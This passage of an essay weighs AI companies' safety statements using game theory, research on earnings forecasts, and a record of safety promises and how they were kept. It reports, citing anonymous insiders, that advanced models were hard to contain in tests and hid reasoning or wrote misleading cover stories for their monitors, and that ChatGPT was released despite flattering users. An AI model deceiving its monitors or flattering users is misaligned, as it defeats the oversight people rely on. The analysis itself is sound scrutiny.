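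Decisions that require sacrifice are easier to observe. When Axios asked about employees' fears, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to its recent delay in training a model. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say about the danger. But the company delayed because it wanted better safeguards, so the delay doesn't support a claim that current ones are good enough.

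Some critics think safety researchers' behaviour doesn't match their alarm. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) notes that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Wennerberg writes that most people who believed that would panic, but Hubinger works at one of the companies building the technology. Wennerberg contrasts him with activists who have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, whose sincerity nobody questions.

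Wennerberg accepts that the researchers are sincere, and Hubinger's job is weak evidence against their sincerity. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone could reasonably take the job to work on preventing that at the company where the dangerous models are, and someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated could take it for the pay or the research. An action is evidence of a belief only if people who hold the belief are more likely to take it than people who don't. By that test, the bankers' houses are much better evidence than Hubinger's choice of employer.

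### Weighing what employees and former employees say

Former employees have less to lose by speaking. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, a competitor, so he still had interests of his own. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI the same spring and later helped write *AI 2027*, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth as a result, though OpenAI later said it would not take them. His willingness to lose them is good evidence that he believed what he said.

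That agreement is also a reason not to treat former employees' silence as approval, because many could not criticise OpenAI without risking their shares. Even without such agreements, people who leave happy have little reason to make a public statement. Leike and Kokotajlo also left before the models of 2026 existed, so their accounts are better evidence of how OpenAI made decisions in 2024 than of whether its latest safeguards work.

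Current employees know more about the newest models but usually speak anonymously. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills, for an Axios article published on 24 November 2026, that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, which resembles what Feynman found at NASA.

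Even two dozen sources, a large number for a news story, can't establish how common these doubts are. If the two companies employed 8,000 people between them and only 2% thought the newest models were too dangerous to release, that would be 160 people, more than enough to supply every source in the article. The sources may not be independent either, since many could have read the same internal test results or heard the same worried colleague.

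The sources' accounts of what they had seen are more useful than the number of them who were worried. According to Mills, they said that the new models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. These are factual claims about particular systems, and an evaluator with enough access could check them. One researcher also said that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, but this is a prediction, and colleagues who saw the same tests could still disagree with it.

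In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company disputed those claims about its models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. The lack of a denial supports the sources only modestly. A spokesperson would have had an obvious reason to correct them if they were badly wrong about the tests, but companies often avoid discussing unreleased products.

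Statements by named employees are easier to weigh because the employees can be held to them. Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that the speed of development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". He wrote this while quoting an essay by Amodei, his chief executive, so his agreement is not entirely independent, although he has his own knowledge of the research.

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% can be compatible with Amodei's claim that people can make the risks "very small", because Amodei was describing what happens if they make the right choices. Suppose the risk is 1% if people choose well and 30% if they don't. With a 69% chance that they choose well, the overall risk is about 10%. Amodei and Hubinger could agree on all of these figures, but a listener who heard only "very small" would greatly underestimate the overall risk.

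Risk estimates also differ in what they cover. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, thought there was a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI acting against people's intentions would stop them from living normally. He included death, enslavement and indirect effects such as a major war. His estimate covers more outcomes than human extinction and a much shorter period than Hubinger's decade, so averaging the two numbers would be a mistake.

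Selection and incentives can both bias what we hear from employees about AI risk. People who worry about AI may join Anthropic because it promises to take safety seriously, while people who consider building such systems reckless may refuse to work at either company. Calm employees have less reason to contact a journalist than worried ones do. Warning that a model is too powerful to release also advertises its capabilities, and safety researchers may gain staff and influence when their employer takes the danger seriously.

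Many employees, however, own shares in the company they work for, and frightening investors could make those shares worth less. Anthropic had gone public only days before the article appeared. An employee's doubts therefore usually deserve more weight than the same employee's reassurances, although anonymous sources risk less than named ones because they can keep their jobs. There is good evidence that some people who know the unreleased models well are much less confident than their companies' public reassurances suggest, but only weak evidence about whether most of their colleagues agree.

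## Comparing reassurances with warnings from the same people

An employee who owns shares in an AI company usually has more to lose by voicing doubts than by sounding confident, and the same may be true of its chief executive. Leaders such as Amodei and Altman also warn about AI, often in the same essays where they offer reassurance. This suggests a simple rule of believing their warnings and discounting their reassurances.

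If a leader gains only when people are calm, his warnings are stronger evidence than his reassurances. Suppose he calls a model safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 70% of the time when it is dangerous, and otherwise issues a warning. His reassurance is then only about 1.4 times as likely if the model is safe (95 divided by 70). He warns 5% of the time when the model is safe and 30% of the time when it is dangerous, so a warning is six times as likely if the model is dangerous.

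A statement against interest is one that harms the speaker's position if people believe it. American federal courts normally refuse to hear second-hand reports of what someone said outside court, but they make an exception if the person can't testify and a reasonable person would have said something so damaging only if they believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that this exception covers only the damaging parts of a confession, not the self-serving remarks around them. The same caution makes sense with essays about AI. If a leader admits that AI could cause a catastrophe and adds that his company knows how to prevent one, the admission doesn't make the reassurance more believable.

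### How much a costless message can convey

Most public statements by AI leaders are close to what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that listeners can't check and that bring the speaker no penalty if they are false. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements. In their model, a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't sends a message, and the listener then makes a decision that affects them both. If the two want different things, the speaker reveals at most which of several ranges the truth falls in, and there are fewer ranges when their interests are further apart.

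A standard example from Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4* of a game theory course, can be adapted to AI. Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the company knows the figure. Legislators want rules whose strictness matches the risk, while the company wants rules 10 points looser. Each side is worse off the further the rules are from what it wants.

If legislators believed exact figures, a company with a risk of 60 would say 50 and get the rules it wanted. Legislators would learn to add 10 to whatever it said, the company would then subtract 20, and soon legislators could learn nothing from the numbers. But the company can still credibly say whether the risk is above or below 70. Legislators who hear "above 70" set the rules at 85, the middle of that range, and those who hear "below 70" set them at 35. A company with a risk of 75 wants rules at 65, which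 is closer to 85 than to 35, so it truthfully says "above 70". A company with a risk of 65 wants rules at 55, which is closer to 35, so it truthfully says "below 70".

The table shows the most that legislators could learn if the gap were different.

| How much looser the company wants the rules | Ranges the company can credibly report |
|---|---|
| 0 points | the exact risk |
| 5 points | 0 to 53, 53 to 87, 87 to 100 |
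| 10 points | 0 to 70, 70 to 100 |
| 25 points or more | none (any message is compatible with 0 to 100) |

The warnings in this example are more precise than the reassurances. With a 10-point gap, "above 70" narrows the risk to a 30-point range, while "below 70" leaves a 70-point range. The company has an obvious reason to understate the risk, so legislators can believe a claim of low risk only if it is vague. Wolitzky makes a similar point about the extreme case, where it seems natural that a speaker with a known bias can credibly "confess" to the worst.

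Cheap talk can also fail completely when the two sides have a lot in common. Wolitzky notes that there is always a possible outcome in which the speaker's words have nothing to do with the truth and the listener ignores them. Neither has a reason to change, because the listener learns nothing from the words and the speaker can't influence the listener by choosing them more carefully. People who dismiss everything AI companies say about safety are in effect assuming this has already happened.

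The model makes two assumptions that may not hold for AI leaders. It assumes that the speaker knows the truth, but a leader may have sincerely convinced himself of something false. It also assumes that the listener knows which claims would serve the speaker's interests.

### When silence is bad news

Some safety claims can be checked, such as the result of a test that outsiders can repeat. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied speakers who can withhold information but can't lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes this situation and cheap talk as opposite ends of a continuum.

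Suppose five companies have each run the same safety test, with scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and each can publish a certificate of its score that nobody can fake. If no one publishes, customers assume that every company has the average score of 3, so the companies with 4 and 5 publish. Customers then assume that the other three average 2, so the company with 3 publishes. The remaining two average 1.5, so the company with 2 publishes. Only the company with 1 stays silent, and customers can infer that it has the worst score.

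People often don't assume the worst about a company that could publish a safety result and hasn't, though by this logic customers should. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the idea with a laboratory game. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the players on the receiving end weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback about their mistakes. The players with the information were right, on average, about how the others would react, so they could take advantage of this. The public rarely gets such feedback about AI safety, since a hidden test result may stay hidden for years.

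The argument also requires customers to know that a result exists. A company that never ran the test has nothing to publish, and one that did badly can pretend it never ran the test. Even a company with a good result could have a reason to keep it private, because a detailed report on how testers tried to get round a safeguard might help attackers.

Companies can also publish selectively. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a hypothetical share offering where the firm's officers present an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast and an impressive demonstration of new technology. Even if all of it is true, an investor still needs to ask what the officers left out. An AI company's omissions are probably most informative when it stops publishing something it used to publish. If it reported the same test for its last three models but not for the fourth, it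 can't plausibly claim that it never thought of running the test.

### How investors treat good and bad news about earnings

The closest parallel that researchers have measured is managers' forecasts of their own company's profits. Managers know more than investors do and often gain if investors are optimistic. Unlike most safety reassurances, though, their forecasts can soon be checked against audited results.

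*The Role of Supplementary Statements with Management Earnings Forecasts* (Hutton, Miller and Skinner, 2003) compares what managers said alongside forecasts of good and bad news. Some managers added only "soft talk", or general remarks about the business. Others added statements about the future that investors could later verify, such as forecasts of revenue or expenses. Share prices responded to bad news whether or not managers added verifiable statements, but responded to good news only when they did. Managers seem to have understood this, because they were more likely to add verifiable statements to good news than to bad, while they used soft talk about equally often with both.

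"Our safeguards are the strongest in the industry" is soft talk. A company could instead say that its safeguards will block at least 98% of attempts in a named test that outsiders will run in March. If investors in AI companies behaved like those in the study, they would largely ignore the first statement and respond to the second.

Investors also consider a manager's record. Miller (2009), in *Should Managers Provide Forecasts of Earnings?*, reviewed this research, including an early version of Hutton and Stocken's *Prior forecasting accuracy and investor reaction to management earnings forecasts* (2021). Hutton and Stocken found that share prices responded more strongly to forecasts from companies that had been accurate before, and from those that had made forecasts often and regularly. Companies with strong reputations could move prices even with forecasts far from what investors expected.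 Investors then often didn't react to the actual earnings, presumably because they had already learned what they needed from the forecast. *Capital Market Consequences of Managers' Voluntary Disclosure Styles* found a similar effect for individual managers.

The consistency of a forecaster's errors may matter as well as their size. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2016) describes research by Gilles Hilary, Charles Hsu and Rencheng Wang on whether investors might prefer a less accurate forecaster to a more accurate one. The researchers found that managers whose errors varied less had more influence, which makes sense because investors can correct for an error they expect.

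These investors used earnings forecasts to judge another earnings forecast, which is a smaller step than using capability forecasts to judge a safety reassurance.

A share price also reflects only what investors believed. Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, asked whether investors were right. They studied 955 annual forecasts that 600 American companies made between 1996 and 2000, on average about six months before the financial year ended. They called a forecast good news if it was above analysts' average forecast and bad news if it was below. They also estimated how hard each company's earnings were to predict, because investors can't easily tell a biased forecast from an honest mistake when earnings are unpredictable.

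Where bias was hard to detect, companies in financial trouble issued more optimistic forecasts than healthy ones. Rogers and Stocken expected this, because managers who predict a recovery may keep their jobs. But companies in industries dominated by a few firms issued more pessimistic forecasts than others. Their managers had a reason to issue gloomy forecasts, which may discourage competitors from entering a profitable market.

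Investors reacted less to good-news forecasts that were probably too optimistic, and share prices needed no later correction. But they initially took bad news at face value, even though it was also predictably biased, and prices corrected only afterwards. Stocken told Knowledge at Wharton that much academic research would lead people to think bad news was credible, but "it's not good for investors to think that way".

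Managers may also admit a problem but understate it to soften the reaction. Kiplinger's *Bad News on Earnings?* reports that Helen Hurwitz, then a doctoral student at Columbia, found that managers' bad-news forecasts were more likely than their good-news forecasts to overestimate earnings. Her finding and Rogers and Stocken's can both be true, because some managers want to frighten off competitors and others want to keep shareholders calm. An investor who hears bad news has to work out which motive the manager has.

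Rogers and Stocken found that incentives biased earnings forecasts most where bias was hardest to detect. Safety statements are harder to check than almost any earnings forecast, so they could well be more biased, whether they are reassurances or warnings.

### The dispute over warnings about AI

Some people treat AI leaders' warnings as statements against interest, because companies rarely attract customers by saying their product might kill everyone. A warning can also worry shareholders and lead to lawsuits and stricter laws. This argument is common among writers in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and takes AI risk seriously.

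Critics reply that a warning can sell the product, because a company that calls a model too dangerous to release is also telling customers that the model is very capable. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might misuse it, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model nine months later.

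Other critics think leaders want rules that would keep competitors out. In May 2023 Altman asked American senators to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. That October, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, said some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they didn't want to compete with models that anyone can download. LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to suit the companies it is supposed to restrain.

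Rogers and Stocken's finding about concentrated industries gives this accusation some support, since only a few companies build the most advanced AI. But the managers they studied discouraged competitors by making the business look less profitable. A leader who says AI will soon be smarter than people makes the business look extremely valuable, which should attract competitors unless rules keep them out.

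So the plausibility of the accusation depends on which rules a leader supports. In reply to Sacks, Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had backed a California safety law that largely exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. A law like that puts most of the burden on companies such as Anthropic. It could still suit them if they were already doing what it required and a large rival wasn't, but supporting it is poor evidence of a plan to crush start-ups. Altman's licensing proposal is more suspect, because newcomers might have struggled to get a licence.

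The critics also had interests. Meta was giving its models away when LeCun defended open models, and Sacks worked for an administration that opposed most state regulation of AI. This doesn't make either of them wrong, but a listener who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his interests should discount their criticism for the same reason.

Another weakness of the claim that warnings are advertising is that AI companies have better advertisements. Anthropic can point to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to show what its models can do, without inviting anyone to shut the company down. Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that many people outside the companies also expect superintelligence soon, including pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting records. Williams is sceptical that AI will change the world as quickly as they expect,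 but he thinks it would be wrong to dismiss them as charlatans. If people with nothing to sell give similar warnings, a sales motive can't be the whole explanation. Their agreement is a reason to take the danger seriously, but we can't infer much from it about whether a particular chief executive is sincere.

Leaders may also both believe their warnings and benefit from them. Edison seems to have sincerely thought alternating current was dangerous when he campaigned against it in the 1880s, but his main competitor, George Westinghouse, was selling it and he wasn't. A warning about a competitor's technology isn't a statement against interest, even if it's sincere. The same is true when an AI leader warns about downloadable models his company doesn't offer or Chinese laboratories it competes with.

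### Speaking to several audiences at once

AI leaders speak to investors, customers and legislators at the same time. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that a second audience can make a speaker either more or less honest with the first. Suppose a leader wants investors to overestimate a model's power and legislators to underestimate it. He might mislead both in private, but in public an exaggeration that pleases investors will alarm legislators, so the truth may be his best option. But if the leader shares the legislators' aims and badly wants to impress investors, he might be frank with legislators in private and tell them nothing useful in public.

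Outsiders don't know how strong these incentives are. Rogers and Stocken describe a model by Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia in which investors can completely remove the bias from a manager's report if they know the manager's incentives. When they are unsure of those incentives, they can't do this, so they respond less to the report.

In the earlier example, a warning was six times as likely if the model was dangerous as if it was safe. Suppose the leader also gains something from warnings, so that he warns 20% of the time when the model is safe and 35% of the time when it is dangerous. A warning is now only 1.75 times as likely if the model is dangerous. His reassurances are also weak evidence, since they are only about 1.2 times as likely if the model is safe (80 divided by 65). A listener who applied the simple rule to this leader would believe his warnings far too readily.

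General warnings from AI leaders probably fall between these two cases. They can hurt a company, but they could also help it in too many ways to count as confessions.

### Admissions that please nobody

Some statements are unwelcome to every audience, such as a leader's admission that a safeguard failed. It doesn't show customers that the model is more powerful or legislators that the company deserves a licence. Such admissions are much better evidence than a general warning, especially if they include details that outsiders couldn't otherwise have found out.

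In May 2025, OpenAI admitted that an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Users had already noticed the flattery, so this told them little. But OpenAI also disclosed that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off before the release, and that it had released the update anyway because other tests looked good. Only insiders could have known this, and it is good evidence that OpenAI's release process could override a correct warning from its own staff.

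An admission that nobody knows how to do something can be just as useful. In July 2023, OpenAI wrote that it had no solution for steering or controlling a superintelligent AI. The admission had some benefit for the company, which was recruiting researchers to find a solution, but it could have recruited them without going that far. In April 2025, Amodei wrote that AI developers do not understand how their own creations work. Researchers may have made progress since then, but a leader who says either problem is solved should be able to explain what changed.

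Kaplan's remark that Anthropic couldn't rule out a danger from Opus 4 is more ambiguous, because it also made the model sound impressive. OpenAI's admission that people often had to help its research agents is less ambiguous, because it makes the product look weaker. That makes it more believable than the company's claim to have built a research intern.

Even an unwelcome admission can be strategic. Rogers and Stocken cite research suggesting that managers release bad news early to reduce the risk of being sued, and an AI company that expects a leak has a similar reason to speak first. The managers Hurwitz studied admitted to problems but made them sound smaller than they were. It is therefore safer to assume that a problem is at least as bad as the company described. The claim that usually follows an admission, "We have now fixed this," is an ordinary control claim and needs its own evidence.

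Comparisons can be informative too, even from a speaker who always wants the same thing. Wolitzky gives an example from work by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, in which a seller has two products and a buyer will take at most one. The seller doesn't care which one the buyer takes. The buyer learns nothing if the seller says both are excellent, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from one-half to two-thirds. An interviewer could ask an AI leader which of the company's safeguards is weakest, or which of two dangers it is less prepared for. The answer may be more informative than a general assurance that both are under control, as long as the leader has no reason to prefer one answer over another. The leader of a company that earns most of its money from coding tools, for example, may prefer to name a weakness in something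 else.

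## Checking what became of earlier safety statements

A company that announces it has fixed a safeguard has usually made similar announcements before, and a listener can look up how they turned out. These are the best record for judging a new safety statement, because the speaker, subject and incentive are much the same. A leader's capability forecasts are a weaker guide because they are about a different subject, and Tetlock's experts kept only part of their calibration when the subject changed. Past safeguard deadlines are also the only direct way to estimate *s*, the factor by which safeguards take longer than a leader says.

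### What to write down

A useful record has five entries for each statement:

1. the exact wording, copied when the speaker made the statement;
2. the deadline, or the event that is supposed to trigger action;
3. any later revision, with its date and the speaker's reason for it;
4. the outcome;
5. who judged the outcome.

Revisions matter more for safety statements than they did for capability forecasts. Musk can't change what he said in 2019 about robotaxis, but a company can rewrite a safety policy before having to act on it, and then truthfully say that it has always followed its policy.

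Promises and forecasts about safety belong in separate lists because they fail for different reasons. A company may break a promise because its priorities changed or because it was never sincere, whereas a company that wrongly predicts that researchers will solve a safety problem has misjudged the problem, perhaps in good faith. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) included a promise to devote a fifth of the company's computing power to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. It also set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years, which belongs with the forecasts.

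### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this research over four years. "To date" limited the promise to a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its computing power has grown tenfold since then, that fifth is only 2% of what it has now. OpenAI called its new Superalignment team its main bet but expected other teams to contribute, so computing power used elsewhere in the company might also count toward the promise.

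OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20%. Managers had routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One of the six said OpenAI had never told the team whether the pledge meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. The sources agreed that there was a shortage but disagreed about when it became severe. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

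Later in 2024, after American senators asked whether it would honour the pledge, OpenAI said it had committed the computing power "to AI safety over a multi-year period". AI safety is much broader than controlling superintelligence, and could include work on filters for today's chatbots. "Multi-year" also has no end date, whereas the original four years run out in July 2027.

OpenAI broke the promise as the team understood it. The evidence for this is fairly good, since six anonymous sources and one named source gave compatible accounts. On the loosest reading, OpenAI still has until the summer of 2027 to keep the promise, and only its internal figures could show whether it is on course. Anyone who had written down the wording in 2023 would have noticed these gaps before relying on the pledge.

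### Sixteen companies and the White House

The largest attempt to score safety promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments, most of them in 2023. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws and publish reports on what their models can do.

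The eight commitments were too vague to score directly, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the White House text. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

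The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company could get a zero without having broken its word, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and it could keep the others without saying so. It might have good reason not to describe in detail how it protects its model weights, since that could help a thief. A company that keeps 80% of its commitments and documents two-thirds of those will score about 53%, the same as a company that keeps 53% and documents them all.

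Scores can also be too generous. Eight companies got credit for the commitment to label AI-generated sound and images even though they didn't make models that produce either. Wang and colleagues gave points for steps toward meeting a commitment even if the company was also doing things that undermined it. They also left out press reports and leaks, so the shortage of computing power on OpenAI's Superalignment team could not lower OpenAI's score. OpenAI still didn't get the point for giving its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority, which only Google and Inflection received.

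All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers, but none got the point for helping the public understand the technology's limits and effects. A listener who wants to know whether promises change what companies do should therefore look mainly at promises that require companies to give something up. Even then, Wang and colleagues point out that the public can't tell whether a company acted because of its commitment or would have done the same without it.

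The scope of the commitments is another problem. In July 2023 they applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so a company that never caught up with the leaders would have had nothing to do under them. For the companies that signed that September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best.

### Frameworks and reports that came late

Promises to publish something by a date are the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether the document exists. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies that require stronger protections when models reach dangerous capabilities. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft published theirs shortly before it, which is some evidence that deadlines get companies to publish.

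Musk's xAI published a draft in time for Paris and said it would issue a revised version within three months. TechCrunch reported that the deadline passed in May without acknowledgement from the company. xAI published a finished framework in August. Z.ai, a Chinese company that had signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu, still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

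Companies have also released models before publishing safety reports on them, or without publishing any. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a first, short report about three weeks later. It said the earlier release had been experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. Both companies had told the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, but the text set no deadline and left room to argue about which models were significant. Neither company clearly broke its word, but people who expected to read about the risks before the public could use these models were unable to.

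### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It wrote that the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces the commitment to pause through the earlier versions. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

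When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the public case for action.
- Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the safeguards it would need for future models might be impossible for one company to build alone. It cited a RAND report which judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

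Anthropic added that it could have defined its future standards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

These reasons are plausible, and Anthropic published them. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. The employee who led the rewrite thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, and said he had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year. If so, the debate inside Anthropic had begun before it restated the commitment in May 2025, and readers at that time had no way of knowing the commitment might not last.

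Anthropic withdrew the promise after 29 months, before it had to pause, so the promise was never tested. An open withdrawal with reasons reflects much better on the company's honesty than a secret breach would. The difference is smaller when deciding whether to rely on the next promise, because either way people don't get the protection they were told to expect. Amodei now promises to stop if he and his colleagues ever conclude that they can't build AI safely. This promise is vaguer than the earlier one, and no procedure prevents them from revising it.

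Some smaller revisions came at convenient times. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy change log that on 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 with that security. The safeguards were ready on time, but they had to meet a slightly easier standard than Anthropic had set earlier. Anthropic called the revision minor, and outsiders can't tell whether it could have met the old standard.

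Anthropic also reports its own lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The disclosure is to its credit, since probably nobody outside would have noticed. But the company itself judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it loosened the rule it had missed, extending the permitted time between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

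Nine months after dropping its written commitment, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Its policy allowed it to pause but did not require it to. Someone who had predicted Anthropic's conduct only from its written promises would not have expected it to drop the commitment in February or to pause in November.

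OpenAI also loosened its promises in April 2025, when it changed its framework so that it could relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. A promise with this condition depends partly on what the least careful company in the industry does, which the speaker doesn't control.

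### Goals with dates

Anthropic replaced some of its old requirements with the Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), a public list of safety goals with target dates. The company logs each change to the list and grades its own progress. The goals are not binding, but they are the closest any AI company leader has come to producing a record of safeguard deadlines.

One of Anthropic's goals was to develop a way to attack its own safeguards that would find more weaknesses than hundreds of outside volunteers had. Anthropic set the goal on 19 February 2026, with a target date of 1 January 2027, and completed it on 6 October 2026, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). Its automated system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two, compared with weeks or months for the volunteers. The work took 229 of the planned 316 days, so *s* was about 0.7.

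Another goal was the first phase of two ambitious security projects. Anthropic set detailed goals for them in early April with a target of 15 May, but in May it moved the date to 30 September. It said it had shifted staff and resources to other security improvements it thought would do more good. In October it announced it had broadly achieved the aims, although it hadn't concentrated on physical security. If the work finished on the revised date, it took about 4.2 times as long as first planned.

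In the earlier example, a capability was due in 24 months and safeguards in 18, so the readiness claim holds as long as *s* is less than four-thirds of *c*. Company leaders' scored forecasts about software suggested a *c* between 1 and 3, which puts the upper limit for *s* between about 1.3 and 4. One of Anthropic's projects fell well below that range and the other above it. Two projects are too few to establish a typical delay. Anthropic also chose goals it considered ambitious but achievable, so harder research could easily take longer.

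For its alignment goal, Anthropic planned a set of checks that Claude behaves according to its constitution, the document that describes how the company wants Claude to act. It carried out several of them but admitted that it had tested its own arguments for Claude's safety less extensively than it intended. In October it retired the goal while it considered which goals would be most useful. It still had goals with target dates for security, safeguards and policy, but none for alignment, where outsiders would probably most want one.

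The table puts these promises together with others that had a date or a clear condition.

| Promise | Due | What happened | Who can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023: a fifth of its computing power for controlling superintelligence | July 2027 | the main team got far less and OpenAI disbanded it | OpenAI, from internal figures |
| Anthropic, September 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | when needed | withdrawn in February 2026 | Anthropic |
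| xAI, February 2025: revised framework | May 2025 | three months late | anyone |
| Anthropic, November 2025: sabotage risk reports on more capable models | with later models | published for the next such model, Opus 4.6 | anyone |
| Anthropic, February 2026: risk reports every three to six months | August 2026 | published in February and August | anyone |
| Anthropic, February 2026: better attacks on its own safeguards | January 2027 | almost three months early | Anthropic |
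| Anthropic, April 2026: first phase of security projects | May 2026 | broadly done, months late | Anthropic |

Companies kept three of the seven promises on time. The seven aren't a random sample, since five come from Anthropic, which publishes more dated promises and keeps a public log of changes. Even if they were random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 82%. A company that never promises anything specific can't fail this check, so comparing companies by the share of promises they keep would reward the vague ones. It makes more sense to compare a company with its own past, and to treat a lack of checkable promises as a reason for caution.

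A company can also publish a report as promised but get its contents wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, about six months after the first, but METR later found that it understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Amodei judges Anthropic's record more favorably than its critics do. He concedes "many mistakes" but writes that the record supports the company's overall strategy and that it has several times given up revenue or part of its lead. He can cite one recent promise that the company is keeping. In the autumn of 2026 it committed to giving independent evaluators access much like an employee's, and by November it had begun working with them. Its policy proposals are due soon, on 15 December 2026 and 15 January 2027.

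### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Someone without time to build a record can use one compiled by others. Twice a year the Future of Life Institute asks outside experts to grade AI companies' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The scale runs from 0 (F) to 4 (A). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the leading companies' scores, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives scores from a year earlier.

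| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | F |

DeepSeek and Mistral also failed. No company did better than C− for its plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival.

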